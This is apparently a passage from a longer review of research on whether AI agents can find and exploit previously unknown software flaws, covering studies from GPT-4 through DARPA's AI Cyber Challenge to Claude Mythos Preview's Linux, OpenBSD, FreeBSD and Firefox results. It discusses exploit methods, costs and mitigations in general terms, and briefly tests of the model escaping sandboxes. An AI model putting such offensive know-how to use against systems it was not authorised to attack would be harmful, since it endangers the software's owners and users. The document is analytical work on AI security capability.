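Yue and colleagues had tested models that write one answer and stop, and suggested that agents might learn more from reinforcement learning. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small set of documents. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A third version, trained to imitate expert examples on the same practice questions, solved 73. The reinforcement learning didn't include mathematics problems, and it made no difference when the model attempted them without the search tool.

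The gain from 77 to 81 is weak evidence. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model never did and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator couldn't and failed on only one that the imitator solved, a split at least that uneven having only about a 2% probability by chance. Imitation also reduced the number of different search sequences the agent tried from about 40 per question to 15. But imitation can also broaden a model's abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's long solutions could solve more problems than its own base model.

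*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can extend an agent's abilities. The researchers trained agents on programming, tool use, database queries and a simple grid game. The trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew, the reverse of the earlier result for single answers. The researchers also put both versions in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained agent made the better choice in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those in the game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from such mistakes, the trained agent completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

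So the training had mainly taught the agents to recover. Their advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the researchers allowed only a few steps. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to most of the trained agents' individual actions but much lower probability to their complete successful runs, as in the five-step example above. Part of that gap must come from wording, since an agent can explain the same plan in many ways.

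*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* attributes its gains to changes in how often the model uses strategies that the base model already had, which some researchers would not count as a new ability. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from April, still called the base model's limits "largely unbreached", and attributed this to the huge number of possible actions and the scarcity of rewards. The results suggest that reinforcement learning on single answers mostly makes better use of existing abilities, while agents can also learn to join familiar steps into sequences that the base model would almost never complete. Learning to join steps may be enough for exploits, because an attack chain can consist of familiar steps, and developing one involves many failures that the program's response helps to explain. However, none of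 these experiments used security tasks, and they relied mainly on open models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Training on security tasks

Published studies of training on security tasks have mostly used imitation, sometimes with a check to select the examples. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues built a collection of 658 capture-the-flag challenges and trained models on 486 successful runs by other models (*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, 2025). A 32-billion-parameter model's average score on three separate contest benchmarks, with one attempt per task, rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. Its score rose from 65.9% to 83.5% on school-level challenges and from 5.0% to 17.5% on professional ones.

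The trained model slightly outscored both of the models whose runs it had learned from, which averaged 30.3% and 24.5%. The flag check probably explains this, because it removed those models' failed runs and left only successful ones to copy, whereas the chess models had to rely on errors cancelling out. Human knowledge still helped, as the average number of practice challenges solved rose from 168 to 217 when models could read people's published accounts of them. Zhuo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning on these challenges to future work.

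Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on material about more than 4,500 published flaws, then asked it to write proof-of-concept exploits for other published flaws. Its average score on flaws that allow remote code execution (running code on someone else's machine) rose from 6.58 to 9.38 out of 26. Its average on path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, fell from 13.53 to 10.18. Chen and colleagues suspect that path traversal depends more on remembering simple attack patterns, and remote code execution more on reasoning through several steps.

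These scores are a poor measure of whether the exploits work. Another language model assigned them by comparing each answer with a reference exploit, and nobody ran the code. The scores also cover documentation and the avoidance of side effects. Of the 2.80 points gained on remote code execution, 0.87 came from safer behaviour and only 0.26 from targeting the right flaw more accurately. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 4.10 on the same test, lower than the small model before its training, and that is hard to accept as a ranking of skill. Language-model judges can also be inconsistent. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that when its developers tried one, it gave different verdicts on the same proof of concept from one run to the next.

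The two studies show that a modest amount of specialised material can improve a small model, though unevenly. They provide little evidence about how the strongest models acquired their skills, and Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for exploit work.

### A comparison with mathematics

Mathematics has an even stricter check, because the program Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its language. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, recounts that in May 2026 a Google DeepMind team used its system AlphaProof Nexus to settle nine of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, with Lean proofs. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless a large class of famously hard problems turns out to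 be easy. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof came from an unreleased internal model and has a Lean version. Lean can't check whether a proof's ideas are new, and a finished proof doesn't show which stage of training made it possible. The best evidence of originality is the opinion of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. In messages that Aaronson quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Moshkovitz writes that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of encoding information that such proofs use as a building block. This was a first reaction to a paper that Moshkovitz found almost unreadable, but Moshkovitz knew the existing codes well and could say which ones the model had not used. The reaction describes a new technique, the mathematical counterpart of a level 3 result. Moshkovitz still thinks that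 a proof using a more natural code may exist, in which case the strangeness comes from the model's approach and not from the problem.

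## Early experiments with security flaws, 2024 to early 2026

In spring 2024, GPT-4 could exploit most of the flaws in a small test when given a description of each one, but hardly any without the descriptions. Two years later, an agent found a serious flaw dating from 2003 by reading the Linux source code. Later models have surpassed every result from this period. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help. The early experiments are still relevant to the imitation argument because they show how much of the work people had to do for the models and how that share shrank.

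### GPT-4 and fifteen published flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 published flaws in open-source software, mostly websites and web applications. The flaws were one-day vulnerabilities, a kind of N-day, and 14 of them came from the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number and a short description. The researchers set up the vulnerable programs in an isolated environment and built a simple 91-line agent that gave a model a browser, a terminal, a file editor and web search.

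With the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw (7%).

Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. This gap fits the imitation argument well. A CVE description summarises what somebody has already discovered, so a model that needs one is following human instructions and has not discovered the flaw itself.

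Without a description of the flaw, the GPT-4 agent still identified the right one in 5 of 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. If the description had only told the agent where to look, the agent should have exploited most of the flaws it found by itself. Fang and colleagues suspect that it lacked room to plan, since a model can take in only so much text at once. They also saw it settle on one type of attack and never try another. A less flattering explanation is that the description let the agent look up the answer.

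The security researcher Chris Rohlf argued for that explanation in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the official US database entry for each flaw linked to them. Fang and colleagues had partly guarded against memorisation, since 11 of their 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited 9 of those. But a training cutoff does not stop an agent from finding exploits through web search. Rohlf also gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, without web search, and GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain.

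Rohlf also objected that fifteen flaws are a tiny sample of the thousands published each year, and that choosing flaws that are easy to reproduce probably favours easy ones. Fang and colleagues released no prompts, agent code or model outputs, and say that OpenAI had asked them to withhold the prompts. As a result, nobody outside the team could check whether the agent had copied an exploit or worked one out. Rohlf showed that copying was possible and likely, so the 87% is nearly useless as evidence of original work, even at level 1.

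### When "zero-day" meant new to the model

Several of the same researchers then tried to get agents to succeed without the description. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) divided the work among several GPT-4 agents. A planner explores a website and decides what to try, a manager assigns the work and passes on information from earlier attempts, and six other agents carry out the attacks, most of them specialising in one kind of flaw or one tool. This arrangement addresses the weakness Fang and colleagues had seen, because one specialist can fail without the whole attempt getting stuck.

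The test consisted of 14 web flaws, and this time the researchers made sure that the agents didn't search for them online.

| Test | One attempt | Within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 flaws, one agent with descriptions | 40% | 87% |
| 15 flaws, one agent without descriptions | not given | 7% |
| 14 flaws, one agent without descriptions | about 4% | about 21% |
| 14 flaws, team of agents without descriptions | 18% | 42% |

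If the team had had an 18% chance of exploiting any given flaw on each attempt, it would have exploited about 63% of the flaws at least once in five attempts. It actually exploited 42%, so its successes were concentrated on some of the flaws. Two of the flaws it never exploited were on pages that the websites didn't visibly link to.

The word "zero-day" in the title has misled people. Zhu and colleagues use it for a flaw unknown to whoever runs the vulnerable system. All 14 flaws had public CVE entries dated between February and May 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended. They were new to the model, and the test treated them as new to the victim, but security specialists already knew about them. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on another attack agent, notes that this is not the usual meaning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless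 describes the same flaws as "unpublished, previously unknown", which wrongly implies that the model was the first to find them.

Rediscovering a known flaw without a description of it is still a fair test of whether a model can find flaws, but this test was generous to the agents. Each website contained at least one flaw that the researchers had already exploited by hand, and the agents received login details where they needed them. Each specialist agent also had five or six documents about its kind of flaw, chosen from the web by the researchers. The agents therefore still had human guidance on how to attack that type of program, although nobody told them what was wrong with a particular one. Removing the documents cut the success rate per attempt by slightly more than half.

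In one run, an agent went slightly beyond rediscovery by exploiting a flaw of the type listed in the CVE entry, but in a part of the program the entry didn't mention. Zhu and colleagues note this in passing and don't say whether anyone had already reported the flaw.

### SQLite, 2024

The first two public cases of AI systems finding previously unknown flaws both involved SQLite, a widely used database program. In August 2024, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. The organisers had planted flaws in real programs, and DARPA (2024) reported that the contestants' systems also found one genuine bug in SQLite. Bugs of this type usually only crash the program.

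That result prompted a Google team to search SQLite for a more serious flaw. The team's agent, Big Sleep, used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro with tools for browsing code and running programs under observation. Google Project Zero (2024) reports that the agent found a stack buffer underflow, a mistake that lets a program write to memory just before the area set aside for the data. The team judged the flaw likely to be exploitable. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code appeared in an official release.

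Google's researchers chose the agent's starting points. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones, and gave the agent one change at a time with the task of finding related problems elsewhere. They thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because a known change gives the agent a specific theory to start from. The flaw the agent found was only loosely related to the change it was given. It began with a vague hypothesis about a different part of the code, tested it, adapted when its first test failed to run, and caused a crash. It explained the mistake clearly only after the crash, which supplied information that wasn't in the model's training data or in anything the researchers had told it.

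The code was new, so the flaw's having gone undetected was only weak evidence that it was hard to find. SQLite's developers and Google already tested the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to make it fail. However, one of the standard fuzzing set-ups left out the component containing the flaw, and another used an older version that didn't have the flaw. The Big Sleep team fuzzed the right component for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. Even so, they thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as their agent. They didn't publish how many times they ran the agent or how many false alarms it raised, so it is unclear how often it failed before it succeeded.

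### One hundred readings of the same code

The security researcher Sean Heelan did publish such figures, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. In 2025 Heelan was examining the code that shares files over a network in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who controls the kernel controls the machine. Heelan had already found a use-after-free in this code, a mistake in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and wanted to know whether OpenAI's model o3 could find it too.

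The model had no tools, so it couldn't run anything. Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of code, explained the code's purpose, told it to look for use-after-free mistakes, and urged it not to report anything doubtful. In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times, and raised 28 false alarms. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

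Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once, but one of its other reports correctly described a flaw that Heelan had not known about. This flaw was also a use-after-free involving the same piece of data, but it arises only when two connections to the server act at the same time. To spot it, the model had to work out how separate parts of the program could interfere with each other.

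At a 1% success rate, 100 runs have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Heelan estimates the ratio of useful to useless reports at about 1 to 50, and no program sorted them, so the discovery depended on an expert who knew the code well enough to recognise the true report. Heelan had also chosen which code to examine and what kind of mistake to look for. The new flaw was closely related to a known one, which makes it weaker evidence of originality than the headline "zero-day" suggests.

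o3 did better than Heelan, the expert, in one respect. Its report on the new flaw made him realise that his proposed repair for the old one was inadequate. Some of the model's earlier reports had recommended the same repair, but others had identified the problem. The error was evidently easy to make, but it didn't dominate the model's answers the way a shared blunder can in chess.

### A contest without human help

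In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched for and repaired software flaws for about 143 hours with no human intervention. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Together, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early reports listed 70 planted flaws, a number DARPA later corrected. The average cost was about $152 per successful task, which could be finding a flaw, repairing one or assessing somebody else's report.

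The organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on historical ones, so finding them shows skill but adds nothing new. The contest software was real, though, and it also contained flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, one of which the program's own maintainers had found and fixed in the meantime. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the contest records, counts 25 in 10 projects. Every team found at least one.

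All seven systems used fuzzing as well as language models. When Zhang, Park and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing by itself under good conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams found 22 of the 29 it missed, and the researchers credit the language models with most of that advantage, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. A model can read the code to learn that an input must be, for example, a valid PDF file with a particular structure, which random variation almost never produces. In 15 of the 22 cases, the task pointed the system to a recent change in the code, much as Google's researchers had done for Big Sleep. Some of the flaws that no team found could be reached only through several steps of encoding or encryption, where the models' small errors accumulated.

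False alarms varied widely between teams. The share of correct submissions ranged from 43% to 95% across the seven teams, and four teams reached 89% or above, according to the award presentation by DARPA's programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Those figures include repairs, which fail more often than discoveries. They are still far better than Heelan's 1 in 50, mainly because a system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing it, and could test that input before submitting it.

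The ranking is a limited measure of the models' abilities. Each team had one run, and several systems broke down during it, two of them probably because a single large program filled their disks. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system which applied standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. People had also spent two years building these systems and had put a great deal of expert knowledge into the fuzzers and the rules for dividing up the work. The systems only had to produce a crash, not an exploit.

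### A flaw from 2003

By early 2026, most of that machinery was optional. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for security flaws in the Linux kernel. A short script started the agent once for each source file and pointed it to that file. Carlini did not choose which parts of the code were promising or what kind of mistake to look for.

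One result was a heap buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write more data into a reserved area of memory than the area can hold. The flaw had been in the kernel's server for a network file-sharing system since 2003, and it allowed an attacker to overwrite the kernel's memory from another machine. Michael Lynch, in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026), explains that recognising it requires detailed knowledge of how the file-sharing system works, not just familiarity with common mistakes. Carlini told a security conference that the model had found several such overflows, and said of this class of flaw, "I have never found one of these in my life before." The kernel's developers have since fixed the file-sharing flaw, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026).

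This is the strongest level 2 result of the period. Linux is among the most closely examined programs in the world, yet reviewers and fuzzers had missed a flaw that an attacker could reach over a network for 23 years. The flaw was an overflow, which is a very old kind of mistake, so the discovery added no new method.

The search's efficiency is harder to judge, because Carlini published no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Lynch counted five Linux flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported. Carlini had several hundred more crashes but wouldn't send them to the kernel's developers before checking them, and some may be duplicates or harmless. The search also took a very large number of runs, since "one run per file" covers a program as large as Linux. When Carlini repeated it, Anthropic models released a few months earlier found only a small fraction as much. The human role had shifted from guiding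 the search to checking its results, and one expert could not check them all.

### Better at finding than at exploiting

None of these four discoveries came with a published exploit that took control of a machine. Big Sleep and the contest systems produced only crashes, o3 wrote a report, and the public accounts of the Linux flaw describe how to trigger it but don't demonstrate a takeover. In the Firefox trial described earlier, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 for exploits, and almost every attempt failed.

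Fang and colleagues had found the reverse in 2024, when GPT-4 could exploit flaws but not find them. By 2026, models had become much better at reading code, but the targets had also changed. Many of the 2024 flaws needed only a few lines to exploit once someone knew about them, and the agent may have found those lines online. The 2026 targets, browsers and kernels protected by mitigations, were harder to exploit.

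Models could already write working exploits for a smaller target. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan gave agents using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 an unpublished flaw in QuickJS, a compact program that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. Heelan's own Opus 4.5 agent had found the flaw. The agents produced more than 40 working exploits across six combinations of mitigations and goals. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six, and its run on the hardest took just over three hours and cost about $50.

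Heelan cautioned that QuickJS has at most a tenth of the code and complexity of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the exploits got past the mitigations through weaknesses human attackers already use. GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest task was new to Heelan, who could find no written example of it but wouldn't be surprised if professionals knew it. Heelan also thought that contests, planted flaws and old vulnerabilities revealed little about how agents would perform against hard targets. He urged AI companies to run their agents against the Linux kernel and Firefox on a huge budget and publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero.

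## Claude Mythos Preview: unknown flaws and working exploits in real software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a study close to the one Heelan had asked for. Its researchers had spent several weeks running a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, against operating systems, browsers and other heavily tested programs. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and write working exploits for them. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. It first gave access to selected companies and open-source projects so that they could repair their own software.

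Outsiders could check only a small part of this. Developers had patched less than 1% of the flaws at the time, so the study describes most of them in general terms. For some, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document, which lets anyone confirm later that the company had that document in April. A hash can't show that the exploit in the document works. Carlini and colleagues say the exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones.

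### How the searches worked

Each run took place on a machine that held the program and its source code and was isolated from the internet. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw, and it then worked alone. It finished with either a proof of concept or a statement that it had found nothing. The researchers ran many copies in parallel and started each from a different source file, so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. The model had already rated the files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain an interesting mistake, and the search began with the highest-rated files. Another copy of the model then discarded reports that were correct but unimportant. Professional security contractors checked the reports of the most severe remaining flaws before Anthropic sent them to the developers.

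People chose the programs and built the scaffold, but they gave Mythos Preview less direction than Big Sleep or o3 received. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

Most of the flaws were mistakes in handling memory, which an automatic check can confirm. Carlini and colleagues say that the model also found many logic errors, including ways to log in without a password, but that they can't confirm those as reliably.

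Carlini and colleagues also tested the model on programs whose source code isn't public. The model reconstructed plausible source code from the finished program, searched it for flaws, and checked the suspected flaws against the original program. They report flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. These could be good evidence against the imitation argument, because people have published much less about code they can't read. However, none of the details were public in April.

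### Working exploits for Firefox and other programs

The study's best-known figure is the 181 exploits Mythos Preview produced in a rerun of the Firefox trial, where Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview gained partial control in 29 more attempts. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, a document about its abilities and risks, the rerun used 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of Firefox. Mythos Preview made five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all. An attempt counted as a success if the model could run code of its own choice. As before, the test left out the browser's sandbox.

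Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from, and the whole test produced exploits for only four distinct flaws. Anthropic then repeated the test without crashes from those two flaws. The rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card's charts, although the model still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts. Mythos Preview could therefore exploit two flaws very reliably and others only occasionally.

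Picking the two best flaws from a long list of crashes is also a useful skill, but it can lower a model's success rate. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, an older model, Sonnet 4.6, gained at least partial control in 12.0% of attempts, up from 4.4%. After reading a few of its runs, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised the same two flaws as the most promising, failed to exploit them, and neglected the rest.

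A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters a program. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash in each run from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 250 and 275 crashes at the two lowest grades, one at grade 3, and none at grade 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades and a handful at grades 3 and 4, and it reached grade 5 on ten separate programs, about once every 700 runs. All ten programs had the latest patches, so the model wasn't exploiting flaws that their developers had already fixed.

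Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find or exploit flaws. They attribute these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, a model can become much better at writing exploits without being trained specifically to write them. The skill may still depend on human examples, since a model's training text includes published accounts of exploits. The explanation also doesn't separate the effects of predicting text from those of reinforcement learning. Even on ordinary programming tasks, reinforcement learning would reward an agent for testing a guess, reading an error message and trying again.

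### Three old flaws

Carlini and colleagues describe three of the now-public flaws in detail. They report that nobody helped the model after the initial request in any of the three cases.

| Program | Age of the flaw | Kind of mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | A missing check combined with an arithmetic overflow | An attacker can crash the machine over a network |
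| FFmpeg, a library that many video services use | 16 years | Writing outside the intended area of memory | A crash, and probably little more |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Copying too much data into a reserved area of memory | An attacker can take complete control of a file server |

The OpenBSD flaw required the most reasoning. It combined two normally harmless mistakes, which became dangerous only under a condition that looks impossible until one considers how the computer handles very large numbers. The FFmpeg flaw is the best evidence that the model can find flaws in code people have already searched thoroughly. Researchers have written papers about fuzzing programs of this type, yet fuzzing and code review had failed to find it. The original mistake dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

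Only the FreeBSD flaw led to a takeover. Mythos Preview searched hundreds of files for several hours, found the flaw and wrote the exploit. The flaw was a fairly easy target because the mitigations that usually protect against this kind of mistake did not apply to that part of the program. An independent company had also exploited the flaw with Opus 4.6, but with human guidance, so Mythos Preview's advance in this case was working without it.

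Public accounts differ on who could carry out the attack. Carlini and colleagues say anyone on the internet could do it without logging in. The official entry, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-4747 (GCVE-0-2026-4747)* (2026), also describes the mistake as one an attacker can trigger without logging in, but attributes the kernel takeover to "an authenticated user".

### The cost of a lucky run

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. That figure is misleading, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, for a total of just under $20,000. If one run in a thousand finds a particular flaw and the average run costs $20, the expected cost of finding it is

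cost per run / chance of success = $20 / 0.001 = $20,000

The $50 figure is the cost of the successful run alone. Carlini and colleagues say the number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings from the same runs, so the average cost was a few hundred dollars per finding, though the famous flaw was the most serious. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000, again for several flaws. These sums cover the model's work but not the human checking, which later turned out to be the slowest part of the process.

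### What the model could not exploit

Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them remotely, because the kernel's layered defenses stopped it. It also could not take over a host computer through a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud companies use to keep customers apart on a shared machine. The flaw lets one customer's system write into the host's memory, and the model could easily have used it to crash the host.

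Mythos Preview did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which it combined two, three or four flaws to gain an administrator's rights. They also gave it a list of 100 known kernel flaws. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the hardest exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. These successes are at level 1, and the model sometimes cited published walkthroughs. Still, the researchers say its exploits for unknown flaws were just as sophisticated.

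Researchers helped the model produce its most serious browser exploit, a web page that gives an attacker control over the visitor's operating system. The model had already found the necessary flaws in several browsers and built the first stage of an exploit for each on its own. The researchers then worked with it to make one of these exploits more severe, but the study doesn't separate their contribution from the model's.

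Carlini and colleagues distinguish mitigations that make an attack tedious from those that block it. They expect the tedious kind to lose much of their value, since a model can work through dull steps quickly and in bulk. Firefox's developers used the blocking kind after outside researchers had escaped its sandbox several times with variations on one technique, changing the design to rule out the whole approach. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the logs of its AI searches contain many attempts at the same technique, all of which the new design defeated. In external tests described in Anthropic's system card, the model was good at escaping from sandboxes with known weaknesses, but found no novel exploit in one that the testers had configured properly and kept up to date.

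### Remembering a flaw and recognising a pattern

Nobody had reported the FreeBSD flaw, so Mythos Preview can't have recalled it, but it may have read about a closely related one. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a post on a sharply sceptical security blog, traces the faulty code to a university project from 2000. One group of developers fixed its copy in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the code without the fix in 2008. The post concludes that the model had the 2007 fix in its training data and that the discovery was "actually just retrieval".

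This goes further than the evidence. A public repair from 2007 may well have been in the training data, but that doesn't show the model used it. Overflows of this sort are among the most familiar programming mistakes, so the model could have recognised this one without any information about the other copy. Even if it did connect the two, people had been able to make the same connection for 17 years. In Abreu and colleagues' terms, that would be combining knowledge from separate sources. The earlier repair does weaken the FreeBSD flaw as evidence of originality, but it doesn't affect the OpenBSD or FFmpeg flaws.

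Mythos Preview also deliberately looks for flaws similar to known ones. According to its report on curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, it used the project's list of past vulnerabilities to search for similar ones.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises a related worry, that language models do best on software resembling their training data, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. The published examples come mostly from such software. A fair test of how far the skill extends would use unusual programs, such as the control systems of factories or medical devices, and include failures in the published results.

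Carlini and colleagues call exploit writing mostly mechanical and describe the techniques the model used as well understood. In their view, only the individual flaws and the way the model combined them were new. Their evidence therefore reaches level 2 on the four-level scale, with some demanding combinations of known techniques.

### Small models shown the same flaws

AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security services, disputed that the discoveries needed a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving the faulty FreeBSD function to eight small or cheap models, all of which found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

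The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the models. One recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and another recovered part of it. A third, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, labeled the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort takes this unevenness to mean that no single model is best at security and that the system around the model matters more.

The models in these tests didn't have to search, because Fort had already isolated the faulty code and often gave hints about what to consider. Choosing where to look is a large part of finding a flaw in a program with thousands of files. A reader of Fort's post gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then gave the repaired version to several models. Six of them read it three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers wrongly called it flawed. Only the model that had solved the OpenBSD problem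 was right every time.

A high rate of false alarms ruins a large search. If one function in 10,000 contains a serious flaw, a model that recognises every flawed function but also flags 1% of the sound ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each real flaw. The repaired function is a hard case because it closely resembles the faulty one, and the small models would probably do better on ordinary code. But a test that uses only flawed code can't measure the rate of false alarms.

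Fort accepts these limits and says that the surrounding system must catch the errors. He also notes that the small models had no tools and produced no working exploits. They could explain which techniques might work against FreeBSD. But when he asked how to fit an attack into the limited space available, none proposed the solution Mythos Preview had found. Several suggested alternatives, which nobody tested.

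AISLE's record on real software is better evidence for Fort's position than the small-model test. By his count, its system had found 15 published flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and more than 180 across over 30 projects since mid-2025. AISLE credits itself and Anthropic with three published flaws each in one FreeBSD release cycle. These counts don't measure severity, and one of the flaws Anthropic found allowed a complete takeover. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, also describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE discovered and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. AISLE's record shows that a well-built system could make similar discoveries without Mythos Preview, but because AISLE uses many models, including Anthropic's, it doesn't show that a small model could do so alone.

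The Decoder reports that another company, Vidoc Security, tried to replicate the discoveries with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an openly available programming agent. Both models are much stronger than most of those Fort tested, but they were available to ordinary customers.

### What the developers of curl and Firefox found

The weakest result came from curl. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), explains that he never got direct access to the model, and that someone else ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him the report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described limitations already covered in curl's documentation, and one was a bug that didn't affect security. Epoch AI counts that bug as a false positive too.

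Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, and he saw no evidence of a significant advance over earlier AI tools. Those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities, though he noted that the first tools had easier bugs to find. The Mythos report also clearly described about twenty bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. He had not seen any AI tool report a new kind of flaw.

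One scan of one program, by an unnamed person with an unstated budget, can't establish how good the model is. It does show that Mythos Preview doesn't find a serious flaw in every old program. Epoch AI suggested that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. At the end of June, however, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE had discovered six of 18 newly disclosed curl vulnerabilities, which suggests that there was still more to find. If those six were in the code that Mythos Preview examined in May, the model missed them.

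Firefox's developers had the opposite experience. Mozilla, which has spent years assessing the work of top security researchers, judged the model "every bit as capable". This is an expert opinion about the quality of the model's findings, not the result of a test in which people and the model searched the same code for the same time. Mozilla had early access as Anthropic's partner, so it wasn't fully independent, but its engineers had to repair every flaw they accepted.

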